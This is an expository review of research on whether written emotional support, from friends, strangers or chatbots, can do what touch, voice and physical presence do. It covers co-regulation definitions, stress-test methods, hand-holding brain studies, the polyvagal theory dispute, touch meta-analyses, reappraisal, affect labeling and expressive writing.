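# Text-Only Emotional Support and Bodily Co-Regulation: What the Evidence Shows

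## What co-regulation is and how it is measured

Emotional support is help in managing a feeling. People give it by talking, touching, and often just being there, but they can also give it entirely in writing. Someone who wakes frightened at two in the morning can text a friend, phone the friend, ask the friend to come over and hold them, or describe the fear to a chatbot. Any of these may leave the person calmer. Researchers disagree about whether they work in the same way, and whether written support lacks something that a voice or a hug provides. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about vocabulary, because researchers use "co-regulation" for both a specific two-way process and almost any occasion on which one person calms another.

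### From emotion regulation to co-regulation

Emotion regulation is any process that changes which emotion a person has, how strong it is or how long it lasts. It is called interpersonal emotion regulation when another person helps. The review *Emotional interdependence* makes the usual distinction between intrinsic regulation, in which people use others to manage their own feelings, and extrinsic regulation, in which they try to change someone else's. When a frightened person texts a friend, the texter's regulation is intrinsic and the friend's reply is extrinsic. In *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life* (2023), 44% of the social interactions that participants recorded involved intrinsic or extrinsic regulation.

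This definition does not mention the body. In *FRIENDS*, Schott, Enser and Weiß (2026) had 106 adults report for two weeks what they had hoped to get from each contact with a friend. The six possible answers were touch and five things a friend can offer by text: problem solving, encouragement, reappraisal (coming to see the situation differently), humor and distraction.

Social buffering is a smaller stress response when a supportive person is present or available. Schott and colleagues distinguish it from interpersonal emotion regulation, which has a goal, because company alone can buffer stress. For example, a friend asleep in the next room may have this effect.

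Butler and Randall (2013), in *Emotional coregulation in close relationships*, define co-regulation more strictly, as a "bidirectional linkage of oscillating emotional channels between partners" that contributes to emotional stability for both. Their "channels" are felt experience, expressive behavior and bodily arousal, not media such as text or voice. If one partner becomes agitated, the other's state shifts in response, that shift affects the first partner in turn, and the swings shrink until both settle at a level that suits the situation. Partners must influence each other, and the disturbance must die down. Two people whose hearts race together through a quarrel are therefore linked but not co-regulating. Butler and Randall cite a study of married couples in which the partners' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, moved together more closely in the less happy marriages.

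Sbarra and Hazan (2008), in *Coregulation, dysregulation, self-regulation*, define co-regulation even more narrowly, as "a pattern of interwoven physiology between romantic partners". In their account, it develops from felt security and the conditioning of the brain's reward systems, as the body learns over time to associate a particular person with relief. Developmental psychologists use the term more broadly. *Coregulation* (2023), a review centered on parents and children, applies it to the way partners continually adjust to each other's behavior as well as biology, which would seem to include two friends texting.

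In the loose sense, co-regulation means being calmed by someone, and writers mix this sense with the strict one. *Healing in a Social Context*, an article on clinicians and patients, uses "coregulation", "social regulation" and "interpersonal emotion regulation" as names for the relief that a close person's presence brings. Its next sentence quotes the strict definition as though it described the same thing.

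Physical closeness does not automatically count as co-regulation, and adults seldom meet the strict standard even in the laboratory. Butler and Randall's review found no conclusive evidence that adult couples co-regulate in their sense; most studies had shown only that partners' states rise and fall together. *Distinguishing emotional coregulation from codysregulation* later looked for the damping pattern in 39 couples discussing their shared habits, and *Coregulation of therapist and client emotion during psychotherapy* looked for it in 227 audio recordings of therapy sessions. Bodily linkage between partners is common, according to the review *Physiological attunement and flourishing* (2025), but in some studies it ran only from women's emotions to men's bodies.

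A chatbot cannot co-regulate under the strict definitions, because it has no heartbeat or cortisol that could become linked with the user's, and no bodily arousal for the user to steady in return. A crisis counselor whom the person has never met doesn't qualify either, because both definitions concern close relationships. A friend who texts has a body that may well respond, but researchers would have to measure whether texting conveys enough to link the two people. The definitions don't settle whether a frightened person calms down while using a chatbot. The factual question is whether the benefits that people credit to co-regulation require bodily exchange.

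### Three claims in "inherently embodied"

Someone who calls this kind of support "inherently embodied" may mean that bodily exchange is part of the definition of co-regulation. No experiment can disprove a definition, and this one doesn't help predict how anyone will feel after text-only support.

The claim may instead be causal, meaning that people do not get the benefit without bodily exchange. Social baseline theory, which treats being near trusted people as the normal human condition, and polyvagal theory, which ties calm to the vagus nerve, both support this claim. If text alone reliably calmed people more than no contact did, the claim would be false for the outcome measured.

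Many people probably mean something milder, that support works without physical presence but works better with it. Only a direct comparison can test this. It should measure the size of the difference for each outcome, since the difference may be large for one and small or absent for another.

The causal claim is harder to refute if it requires only that bodily exchange happened at some earlier time, not during the support itself. If Sbarra and Hazan are right about conditioning, a husband's text message might calm his wife because years of touch have taught her body to relax at any sign of him. An experiment in which partners text each other cannot rule this out. Messages from strangers or a chatbot come closer to a test, because the recipient has no history of touch with the sender.

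### Channel, partner and outcome

The four options open to the frightened person differ along more than one line.

| What the person does | Channel | Who or what replies |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the friend | Text | Friend |
| Phones the friend | Voice | Friend |
| Has the friend come over | Physical presence | Friend |
| Writes to a chatbot | Text | AI |

A study can change the channel but keep the partner, by comparing texting a friend with phoning them, or it can keep the channel and replace the friend with a chatbot. Comparing a friend in the room with a chatbot on a screen changes both at once. If people calm down more with the friend, the reason could be touch, the friendship, or knowing that a human made the effort to come, and the result can't show which. This comparison comes to mind most naturally, which may be why people so often confuse arguments about bodies with arguments about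 machines.

The believed sender is whoever the recipient thinks is replying, which may differ from the actual sender. Experimenters can create this mismatch by labeling a chatbot's message as a human's or the reverse. If the same words comfort people less under an AI label, the cause is their belief about the sender rather than the wording or the channel.

Data from everyday life rarely preserve these distinctions. In *The effects of everyday-life social interactions on anxiety-related autonomic responses*, Gründahl, Weiß and colleagues (2023) fitted 96 young adults with heart sensors for five days and asked them about their most recent interaction up to six times a day. In women, but not in men, heart rate was lower the better they knew the person they were with. The researchers sorted interactions into "direct" (78%) and "virtual" (22%). The virtual group combined phone calls with emails,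 text messages and social media, so the analysis did not separate voice from text. Outside the laboratory, people also choose whom to see and whom to text, so channel and partner tend to vary together.

The outcome measured varies independently of both. "Helped" can mean that the person felt understood, that their level of a stress hormone fell, or that they were less lonely a month later.

### The Trier Social Stress Test

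To test whether support softens stress, researchers need a stressor that works on most people, and the standard one is the Trier Social Stress Test, in use since 1993. Gu, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe the original sequence in *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test*. After resting for half an hour, the participant has ten minutes to prepare a speech, usually for a mock job interview. The participant then speaks for five minutes and does mental arithmetic for another five, all in front of judges who give neutral or discouraging signals. A recovery period of 30 to 70 minutes follows, during which the experimenters keep collecting saliva. The test works because other people are judging and the participant cannot control the outcome. To study support, researchers add something such as a partner in the room or an exchange of messages before the speech.

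The judges' manner matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. In *Multimodal stress assessment*, Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues (2025) put 105 people through the standard test and a friendly version on consecutive days. In the friendly version, the judges responded warmly and filled silences with questions, and participants' cortisol and heart rate rose less. But the arithmetic was also far easier (participants alternately added 10 and 20), so the smaller rises cannot be attributed to warmth alone.

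Researchers usually express the size of such a result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For the cortisol response, Gu and colleagues calculated

*d* = (mean at peak − mean at baseline) / √[(SD²peak + SD²baseline) / 2],

where SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 puts the average of the higher set above about 69% of the lower set, and a *d* of 0.2 puts it above about 58%. By convention the first is a medium effect and the second a small one.

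Gu and colleagues pooled 76 sub-studies with 5,171 participants and found that the Trier test raised cortisol, with a large effect size (*d* = 0.93). They estimated that 32 studies with weaker results were unpublished, and adjusting for these reduced the effect size to 0.55. They saw little cause for concern in the gap, which seems too relaxed because the 95% confidence intervals (0.82 to 1.04 and 0.41 to 0.70) do not overlap. The test clearly works, but perhaps less powerfully than its reputation suggests. Men also respond more strongly than women, so a study whose groups differ in their mix of sexes can produce a difference that has nothing to do with support.

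Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Most researchers aim for 80%. To reach that when comparing two groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, which is 64 for a medium effect of 0.5 and 400 for a small one of 0.2. Gu and colleagues recommend at least 40 participants for a Trier study, but their calculation concerns whether the test raises cortisol at all. Detecting whether a kind message makes the rise smaller takes many more people. If support reduced a rise of 0.93 by a third, the effect would be roughly 0.3, and each group would need about 170 people.

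Small studies often miss real effects, so a finding of "no significant difference" between text and voice among 30 people is weak evidence that the two are equal. When a small study does find a significant difference, chance has usually exaggerated its size, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

### What each measure can miss

The simplest measure is a questionnaire on mood, anxiety or feeling understood, which is also the only direct measure of felt support. However, politeness and expectations can bias the answers. For example, people may report that talking to a friend helped because they think it ought to, or rate a chatbot lower because they think chatbots are hollow.

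Cortisol is harder to fake, but it responds slowly. It keeps rising for some tens of minutes after a stressor, so a saliva sample taken at the end of a short chat mostly reflects what happened before the chat began. Time of day and recent meals also affect it. The absence of a cortisol response does not prove that someone is calm. *Salivary cortisol reactivity to stress in pregnancy* (2026), a review of studies of pregnant women, reported a significant response in only eight of the 16 studies that used the Trier test, although half of the 16 had altered the procedure. Even a clear response may reveal little about how intense the stressor was, since Armario, Labad and Nadal (2020), in *Focusing attention on biological markers of acute stressor intensity*, concluded that most bodily changes under emotional stress do not track the stressor's intensity.

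Heart rate and blood pressure react within seconds to nearly everything. In *Social Support and Longevity*, Vila (2021) found that experiments on social buffering agree well when they measure cortisol but much less well when they measure cardiovascular responses. Vila suggests that one reason is that speaking and mental effort affect the heart and blood vessels regardless of what the person feels. This is a serious problem for comparing channels. For example, people speak during a phone call but not while texting, so their heart rates could differ even if both channels comforted them equally.

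Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. To calculate a common measure of it, researchers square the difference between each interval and the next, average the squares and take the square root. This measure partly reflects the activity of the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, and it often falls under stress. It also changes with movement, so Gründahl and colleagues corrected for movement and for recent caffeine, nicotine and alcohol.

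The link between felt stress and the body's response seems to be real but loose. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed 49 studies that compared the two, mostly using the standard Trier test, and found a significant correlation between felt stress and cortisol in only about a quarter of them. Some of the others may have been too small to detect a modest correlation. Ringgold and colleagues, with a larger sample and a questionnaire about stress during the task itself, found that people who reported more stress showed a larger cortisol rise. Participants' facial movements predicted neither reported stress nor cortisol. A chatbot could therefore make people feel better without changing their cortisol, and a silent companion could change their cortisol without making them feel better.

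The findings on social ties and mortality that Vila describes give no reason to treat felt support as a lesser measure than bodily responses. In a large meta-analysis, perceived support and loneliness both predicted the risk of death, with effect sizes of 1.35 and 1.45, where 1 means no association. The support people had actually received did not significantly predict it. These are correlations, and poor health can itself cause people to lose friends.

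Loneliness scales measure something that changes more slowly than stress. Loneliness is the gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want, so it depends on their whole social life, and one good conversation may hardly change it. The frightened person could be calmer after every late-night exchange and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

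## Theories that place calming in the body

Support plainly depends on bodily exchange in infancy, since a newborn left alone cannot keep warm, find food or settle for long. Several researchers have argued that adult comfort works in a similar way. They disagree about what the body gets from another person, so their theories also differ on how much support text could provide.

### What infants get from a caregiver

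In the 1980s Myron Hofer studied infant rats separated from their mothers. Separation disturbs many bodily functions at once, so he gave back parts of what the mother had provided to see which functions each part restored. The results suggested that different parts of her care regulate different functions, rather than that a single emotional reaction, something like grief, upsets them all. *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* describes his findings that a mother's touch regulates her pups' growth hormone and that the rhythm in which she supplies milk regulates their sleeping and waking. According to *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates*, her warmth maintains an early period in which rat pups barely react to stress, and this protects the developing brain.

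Hofer called these influences "hidden regulators" because, as *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* explains, nothing obvious in the animals' behavior corresponds to them. The pups also regulated their mother's body, so nursing rats come closer to co-regulation in the strict, two-way sense than most of the adult couples that psychologists have studied.

Experimenters partly reversed the effects of separation on growth hormone and on a hormone that drives the stress response by combining artificial feeding with stroking that imitated licking. For these functions, the pups needed physical stimulation, but not necessarily from their mother.

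Human newborns depend on touch for similar reasons. Fotopoulou, von Mohr and Krahé (2021), in *Affective regulation through touch*, explain that newborns make heat mainly by breaking down a special kind of fat, but this doesn't produce enough to keep their temperature steady. Crying works better because it brings someone who will pick the baby up. Holding and feeding then ease the baby's distress by correcting its bodily cause. A parent's voice may soothe the baby too, but only as sound, since the baby doesn't understand the words.

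The older evidence on touch deprivation is hard to interpret. *Touch medicine* recounts René Spitz's mid-twentieth-century descriptions of infants in institutions who had enough food and good hygiene but whom the staff rarely held. Many died, and others developed serious behavioral problems. These infants had also lost their mothers, so the lack of touch may explain only part of the harm.

Randomized trials with premature babies avoid some of this difficulty. *Six weeks that changed the preterm infant brain* reports that a program called the Family Nurture Intervention changed the automatic control of bodily functions in both infants and mothers. The paper calls the connection between the two "autonomic co-regulation" and proposes that it is the baby's primary biological need. The term here means only that the two nervous systems depend on each other, which is less than the strict definition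 requires. Because the program changed the whole relationship between mother and child, its results don't isolate the effect of touch either.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to adults. Adults keep themselves warm and fed, so they no longer depend on anyone else for much of what Hofer's pups lost. Fotopoulou and colleagues acknowledge conceptual and empirical gaps between research on children and research on adults, but their account does suggest a connection. When a mother hugs her baby, her warmth, smell, face and voice arrive together, and after many repetitions the baby's brain treats them as a single source of relief. If so, one of them might later bring relief without the rest. Comfort may begin with the body and later stop depending on it, much as many children learn to count on their fingers and then count without them. A voice on the phone could bring relief, and perhaps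 a written message could too once the child has learned to read, though that last step goes well beyond Fotopoulou and colleagues' evidence.

Hofer's work implies that text can't help with any function that still requires warmth or touch in adults, but it doesn't show which functions those are, or whether feeling less afraid is one of them.

### Social baseline theory

The psychologists James Coan, Lane Beckes and David Sbarra have a different explanation of why company calms adults. *Social Baseline Theory* (2015) starts with people together, whereas most accounts of emotion start with a person alone and treat support as something extra. It proposes that the human brain assumes other people are available, because companions reduce risk and share the work of survival. If two people are keeping watch, each can be less alert to danger. The brain therefore puts less effort into vigilance and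 controlling fear when a trusted person is near. A person who is alone has to do all of this work and tires sooner.

Social baseline theory predicts that brain regions involved in controlling emotion should become less active in a companion's presence, because there is less fear to control. If companions helped by strengthening a person's self-control, these regions should become more active instead.

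The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 hand-holding experiment, *Lending a Hand*, in which Coan, Schaefer and Davidson scanned the brains of 16 very happily married women while threatening them with electric shocks. Each woman watched a screen on which a red X meant a 20% chance of a shock to the ankle and a blue O meant no shock. After each signal she waited 4 to 10 seconds to find out what would happen. She saw 12 signals of each kind while holding her husband's hand, 12 of each while holding the hand of a male stranger she could not see, and 12 of each while holding no hand. The order of the three rounds varied from woman to woman. After each round she rated how unpleasant it had been and how agitated she felt.

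The women found the threat less unpleasant when they held their husband's hand than when they held the stranger's hand or none, and several brain regions that respond to threat were less active. The stranger's hand reduced activity in some of the same regions, but the women did not find the threat less unpleasant. Although all the couples were happy, women who rated their marriage higher showed weaker threat responses in three regions while holding their husband's hand. Only one of these correlations was statistically significant when the researchers examined it separately, and correlations among 16 people are very imprecise.

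Another weakness of the analysis is that Coan and colleagues examined only regions that had responded strongly to threat when the women held no hand. Some regions will have met that criterion partly by chance, and their measured activity would tend to be lower in the other conditions even if holding hands did nothing. The comparison between husband and stranger does not have this problem, and it showed a difference in only one region, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which takes part in deliberate self-control.

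Eleven years later, Coan, Beckes and colleagues (2017) published a much larger follow-up, *Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses*. Using almost the same procedure, they scanned 110 men and women, each of whom brought a spouse, a live-in partner, a dating partner or a friend of the opposite sex.

| | Coan and colleagues, 2006 | Coan and colleagues, 2017 |
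|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 16 happily married women | 110 men and women aged 23 to 26 |
| Brain response, familiar hand against none | Weaker in six regions | Weaker in two regions |
| Unpleasantness, familiar hand against none | Clearly lower (*p* = 0.001) | Slightly lower, not significant (*p* = 0.08) |
| Brain response, stranger's hand against none | Weaker in four regions | No difference |
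| Agitation | Lower with either hand, just short of significance | No difference |

The follow-up partly replicated the brain result for holding a familiar person's hand. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, which had both featured in the first study, were less active than when participants were alone. The follow-up selected regions in the same way as the first study, which can bias this comparison. However, four regions were also less active with a familiar hand than with a stranger's, and the selection does not bias that comparison.

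The result for felt distress is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests in saying that holding a familiar person's hand "attenuates" it. On a nine-point scale where higher numbers were worse, people averaged 5.0 with a familiar hand, 5.3 alone and 5.9 with a stranger's hand. The clear difference was between the familiar hand and the stranger's, and people felt worse holding a stranger's hand than they did alone.

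The kind of relationship made no detectable difference, so friends seemed to do about as well as spouses. Coan and colleagues warn that they could easily have missed a difference because they had fewer than 30 pairs of each kind.

These experiments compared holding a familiar person's hand with holding an unfamiliar person's. In the larger study, only the familiar hand helped, so skin contact alone can't explain the benefit. Neither experiment included a partner who sat nearby without touching or who sent messages from another room. The 2017 paper mentions research in which anxious children reacted less to threatening words when a parent was present but not touching them, and in which pictures of loved ones had effects similar to hand-holding.

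Maffei, Scarpa and colleagues (2025), in *Social anxiety influences the stress-buffering potential of social presence*, tested presence without touch or conversation. Forty young women gave the speech from the Trier Social Stress Test while someone sat silently beside them, a romantic partner for 19 and a stranger for 21. During the speech, the women with partners had a lower average heart rate than the women with strangers (94 against 103 beats per minute), but they reported considerably more anxiety (57 against 45 on a scale from 20 to 80). The bodily and felt outcomes therefore moved in opposite directions, perhaps because being judged in front of someone whose opinion matters is embarrassing. Nobody gave the speech without a companion, so the study can't show whether either kind of companion was better than none.

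Brain activity is also an ambiguous measure of comfort. The region that became less active in the scanner is involved in attention as well as self-control, so people holding a partner's hand may have been thinking about their partner instead of the shock. *Toward a radically embodied neuroscience of attachment and relationships* defends the theory by noting that several hand-holding studies found no region that became more active, which is what one would expect if company makes a threat seem smaller. But at least one study has found increases. *Does Attachment in Adolescence Predict Neural Responses to Handholding in Adulthood?* reports that people who had been securely attached at age 14 showed more activity in regions linked to thinking, emotion and reward when they held a partner's or a stranger's hand than when they were alone. One would expect these people to relax most easily in company.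 A defender could reply that the extra activity reflects pleasure, but if the theory can explain both increases and decreases in activity, it is hard to test with brain scans.

Social baseline theory's prediction for text depends on what counts as proximity. *Social baseline theory* (2022), an update of the theory, predicts that people will find it easier to regulate emotion "in proximity to familiar and predictable others". If this means physical proximity, a friend's message from across town should do little. But in the theory, the brain saves effort because help is available, and a message can convey that. "I'm leaving now, I'll be there in ten minutes" gives a frightened person good reason to be less alert to danger. In the 2017 study, people who generally felt well supported by family and friends showed weaker threat responses while holding a familiar hand, which also suggests that expectations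 matter. On this reading, the theory gives fairly good reason to expect comfort from a trusted person's texts, and less reason to expect it from a stranger on a crisis line or from a chatbot, since neither can come to help in person.

### Polyvagal theory and its critics

Polyvagal theory, which Stephen Porges proposed in the mid-1990s, has influenced therapists more than social baseline theory has, and it is less favorable to text-only support. It concerns the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart, the gut and other organs. The nerve's fibers begin in two main areas of the brainstem, the dorsal motor nucleus toward the back and the nucleus ambiguus further forward. Porges calls the pathway from the nucleus ambiguus "ventral".

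In Porges's theory, calming begins with neuroception, which *Integrating autonomic and affective pathways in borderline personality disorder* defines as a rapid, unconscious assessment of safety or danger from cues such as facial expression, tone of voice and surrounding sounds. If the cues indicate safety, the ventral pathway slows the heart, and the person becomes calm and sociable. If they indicate danger, the body prepares to fight or run. In extreme danger, the dorsal pathway takes over and the person shuts down. Porges also proposes that the dorsal pathway is evolutionarily old, while the ventral one took on a special role in mammals, working with the nerves that control the face and voice. On this account, one person's warm voice can slow another person's heart. Such co-regulation is among the core ideas in his 2025 summary, *Polyvagal Theory*.

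If this theory is right, a text message is a poor way to comfort someone because it lacks a face and a tone of voice, the cues most central to the theory. A phone call should work better, and a silent hug might fall somewhere in between. Researchers can test these predictions without measuring vagus nerve activity.

The theory's physiology has met strong objections. Paul Grossman, a psychophysiologist who has criticized the theory since 2007, described the main objections in an interview with InSight+ (2026). The dorsal motor nucleus mostly controls the gut and usually has only a small effect on heart rate, but Porges says it slows the heart massively when people freeze or dissociate. Grossman cites several studies and a meta-analysis in which people's heart rate hardly changed in such states.

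Grossman also objects to how polyvagal researchers measure vagal activity. Researchers cannot directly record vagal signals to a healthy person's heart without invasive methods, so they rely on respiratory sinus arrhythmia, a pattern in which the heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Polyvagal researchers treat the size of this pattern as a direct measure of ventral vagal activity. Grossman considers it a rough index at best, because it also depends on how the person is breathing. Like heart rate, it could therefore differ between a phone call and a text exchange simply because people speak during the call.

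There is also evidence against polyvagal theory's account of evolution. In *Cardiorespiratory interactions previously identified as mammalian are present in the primitive lungfish*, Monteiro, Taylor and colleagues (2018) found that the nerves from a lungfish's brain to its heart have myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. The lungfish also had a system for varying its heart rate that biologists had thought only mammals had. Polyvagal accounts tend to portray reptiles as mainly defensive, but according to Grossman, reptiles have complex social lives.

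In February 2026, Grossman, Ackland and 37 colleagues brought these criticisms together in *Why the Polyvagal Theory Is Untenable*. They concluded that major parts of the theory lack support and that some conflict with the evidence. Grossman chose whom to invite, so the paper isn't a neutral poll of the field. However, only one person declined, saying they didn't know the theory, and polyvagal writers had cited work by many of those who accepted as support for it.

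Porges replied in the same issue with *When a Critique Becomes Untenable* (2026), arguing that the critics had attacked a "reconstructed proxy" of the theory, confusing anatomy with function and the theory with one of its measurements. *The mammalian regulatory architecture* argues more specifically that the theory holds that mammals came to coordinate myelinated vagal fibers with breathing, face and voice in a new way, and never required that only mammals have these fibers. On this account, a lungfish with myelinated fibers doesn't refute the theory. The Polyvagal Institute, which promotes the theory, complains that two earlier critiques appeared in a special issue edited by Grossman, but that doesn't affect whether they were correct.

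The point about the lungfish is fair, since finding a component in an older animal does not show that it works the same way there. But the defense relies on a claim about reorganization, which is much vaguer than a claim about which animals have which nerves, and it is harder to see what evidence would count against it. Porges also chose not to answer the objections one by one. Whether the dorsal pathway drastically slows the heart when people freeze is a factual question, and complaints about misrepresentation don't settle it. The critics have the stronger argument on physiology.

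A friend's company or a gentle voice may calm people even if polyvagal theory is false. Experiments on social buffering don't depend on how the vagus nerve evolved, so their results stand either way. Grossman and colleagues observe that the psychological parts of the theory mostly come from earlier psychology, so those parts never depended on the anatomy. Grossman also says that therapists need not abandon body-based practices, many of which are far older than the theory. Someone who thinks a phone call comforts people more than a text needs experiments that compare the two, because appealing to the ventral vagus can't prove it.

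### Touch as a separate route

The most obvious thing text lacks is touch, which may do more than signal that somebody is there. The skin contains slow nerve fibers, called C-tactile afferents, that respond best to gentle stroking at a few centimeters per second, about the speed of a caress. They are common in hairy skin, such as the forearm, and sparse in the palm. Fotopoulou and colleagues link them to brain regions that track the state of the body and to the hormone oxytocin, but describe the fibers' social role as "underspecified". The fibers probably contribute little to the effects of hand-holding, which involves mostly the palm and not much stroking.

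Fotopoulou and colleagues argue that touch regulates feeling in several ways at once. It satisfies an expectation of closeness that begins in infancy. It can meet a bodily need directly, as when a parent warms a cold baby. Stroking and tickling can also shift the body's target state, as when a father tickles a sleepy infant to keep it awake until its mother is ready to feed it. They present this as a criticism of social baseline theory, which they think treats touch too much as a signal of protection. Their model is largely a proposal, and they are cautious about which hormones and brain circuits carry out each function. If they are right, a text message could replace touch as a signal that somebody cares, but it could not provide the warming or the stroking.

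Experiments on partners' touch give some support. Kraus, Frick and colleagues (2019), in *Soothing the emotional brain*, showed people a picture of someone close to them who had died. Holding a romantic partner's hand comforted them more than being alone and reduced the response in the anterior cingulate, a region involved in emotion and pain. As in Coan's studies, being alone meant having no partner present, so this comparison by itself doesn't separate the effect of holding hands from the effect of having company.

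The broadest evidence on touch comes from *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health benefits of touch interventions* (Packheiser et al., 2024), which pooled 137 studies comparing touch, such as massage for adults or skin-to-skin contact for newborns, with no touch. Its effect sizes can be read much like Cohen's *d*. In adults, touch reduced pain (0.69), depression (0.59) and momentary anxiety (0.64). In newborns, it helped regulate cortisol (0.78) and increased weight (0.65). These effects are medium to large, but some are probably overestimated. Small studies tended to report larger benefits, and because people know when they are being massaged, their expectations may have improved their questionnaire answers.

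Packheiser and colleagues also compared touch from people with touch from objects or robots. The physical benefits were similar (0.51 for humans and 0.56 for objects and robots), but the mental health benefits were larger with human touch (0.58 against 0.34). This resembles the pattern in Hofer's rats, where stroking had part of its effect regardless of who or what supplied it. The gap in mental health might mean that people benefit from knowing that a person is touching them, in which case the effect would depend on belief as well as physical contact. But the human and artificial touch were tested in different studies, with different participants and procedures, which could also explain the gap.

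In adults, touch from a familiar person and touch from a health professional had nearly the same effect (0.51 and 0.50). A stranger's hand didn't help in the 2017 hand-holding study, but participants in that study were in a scanner, under threat of electric shocks, and couldn't see the stranger. A massage therapist is also a stranger, but one with a recognized role, whom the patient has agreed to be treated by and can usually see. Familiarity may matter less when people have another reason to trust whoever is touching them. A trained volunteer on a text line might benefit from the same kind of trust.

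Almost all of this evidence compares touch with no touch, so it can't show that touch works better than words. Shamay-Tsoory and Eisenberger (2022) cite two experiments that compared comforting touch with verbal support, one on stress and one on the distress of social exclusion, and touch did better in both. These results are evidence that touch has an advantage, at least for those outcomes, but they don't show how much words help a frightened person when nobody is there to hold them.

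## How written words can change a feeling

Written words can change a feeling by changing what a person believes about the facts. A text message saying that a biopsy was benign, for example, can end a week of fear without any touch or tone of voice. Emotional support is harder to explain because the facts usually stay the same. According to the main rival to the bodily theories, much support still works through meaning, which text can convey. Psychologists have studied several ways this could happen, and the evidence for them is uneven.

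### Another reading of events

Reappraisal means changing a feeling by reinterpreting the situation. It takes mental effort and is harder when emotion is strong. Someone who isn't frightened may think of an interpretation that the frightened person cannot find alone. This resembles the sharing of effort that social baseline theory describes, except that the helper doesn't have to be nearby.

Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2023), in *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication*, studied emotional support given entirely in writing. For three weeks, 116 students in Japan posted about distressing experiences on an anonymous forum and tried to comfort one another. They wrote 582 posts and 1,823 replies. Recipients rated how much each reply had eased the feeling, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the average was 3.45. Coders who did not know the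 hypotheses counted how many sentences in each reply used each emotion regulation strategy.

Ratings were 0.10 points higher for each extra sentence of reappraisal and 0.14 points higher for each extra sentence of empathy (understanding, validation or caring). The standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.1 points, so each extra sentence corresponded to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Nozaki and Mikolajczak compared replies to the same post, so differences between the events can't explain the result. But the students chose what to write, and those who wrote more reappraisal may have been better comforters in other ways.

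Reappraisal also seemed to help less when people were more distressed than usual. When a poster's distress was milder than usual for them, each sentence of reappraisal added 0.18 points. When distress was stronger than usual, the estimate was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers reported no such drop for empathy.

A new interpretation of something unpleasant may help more when it comes from a friend. In Sahi, Ninova and Silvers (2021), *With a Little Help From My Friends*, 40 women who looked at unpleasant pictures reported feeling less bad after hearing a friend's recorded reinterpretation of a picture than after reinterpreting one themselves. In a later experiment with another 40 pairs of friends, hearing the friend count slowly did not significantly help, so a familiar voice alone was not enough. The friends read from scripts that the researchers had written, which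 suggests that a good interpretation needn't be the friend's own.

These were recordings, so they don't test text directly. But while preparing the scripts, Sahi and colleagues showed 45 people online the pictures twice, the second time with a written reinterpretation. They kept the 72 reinterpretations that were followed by the largest improvements in ratings. Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the picture a second time.

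Reappraisal, or seeing a situation differently, suits some feelings better than others. Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021), in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, had strangers write to people who were anxious about money or sad about losing a close relationship. Some strangers suggested ways to change the situation, and others suggested reappraisals. On a seven-point scale, anxious recipients rated the practical suggestions 0.68 points higher than the reappraisals, while sad recipients rated the reappraisals higher by the same amount. With only 30 to 39 people receiving each combination, neither gap was statistically significant alone, but the overall pattern was. An anxious person may therefore get more from a plan than from a new perspective.

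### Naming the feeling

Affect labeling is putting a feeling into words. Jarrett (2019) explains in *Twitter study confirms the power of "affect labelling"* that many laboratory studies have found this weakens the feeling, although many people expect it to make the feeling stronger.

The best-known brain evidence is a 2007 study in which the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues scanned 30 people who were looking at photographs of emotional faces. The amygdala, a region that responds to threat, was less active when participants chose a word for the emotion than when they chose a name that suited the person's sex, and a region of the right prefrontal cortex was more active. However, participants were labeling a stranger's expression, and a less active amygdala doesn't show that anyone felt calmer.

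*Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (Fan, Varamesh and colleagues, 2018) looked for the effect in ordinary life. The researchers searched 1.15 billion tweets for statements such as "I feel sad" and found 67,316 that named a bad feeling. Software scored the same users' other tweets from the six hours before and after each statement, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average score started to fall about an hour before the statement and returned to normal within about ten minutes after it.

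At the lowest point of the dip, the average was only about 0.02 below its normal level of 0.10, so the tweets were still mildly positive overall. The feelings themselves may have changed more, since software misreads irony and people who feel awful also tweet about unrelated things.

A more serious problem is that people may announce a feeling when it peaks, and it would then fade even if they hadn't announced it. Fan and colleagues take the contrast between the slow build-up and the fast recovery as a sign that labeling had an effect. But a person who has just written "I feel terrible" has less reason to repeat it, and may change the subject while still feeling terrible. Replies from friends may also have helped. The researchers also excluded anyone who made two such statements within 48 hours, which would remove some people whose bad mood lasted. The timing is consistent with labeling working,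 but it is weak evidence that labeling caused the recovery.

### Writing that nobody answers

The psychologist James Pennebaker developed expressive writing, a method in which people write about their experiences with almost no involvement from anyone else. In his first experiment, published with Sandra Beall in 1986, 46 students wrote on four consecutive days about either a trauma or something trivial. The researchers collected the essays but did not reply to them. Students who wrote about both the facts of the trauma and their feelings were in a worse mood just after writing, but they visited the health center less over the following six months.

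Later studies suggest that the average benefit is small. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies of disclosing thoughts and feelings, mostly in writing, Joanne Frattaroli estimated an average correlation of 0.075 between disclosure and better outcomes (Cohen's *d* of about 0.15). With an effect of that size, the average person who disclosed would do better than about 56% of those who did not. Detecting it would take roughly 700 people per group, so Pennebaker and Beall's study of 46 students could easily have produced a misleading result.

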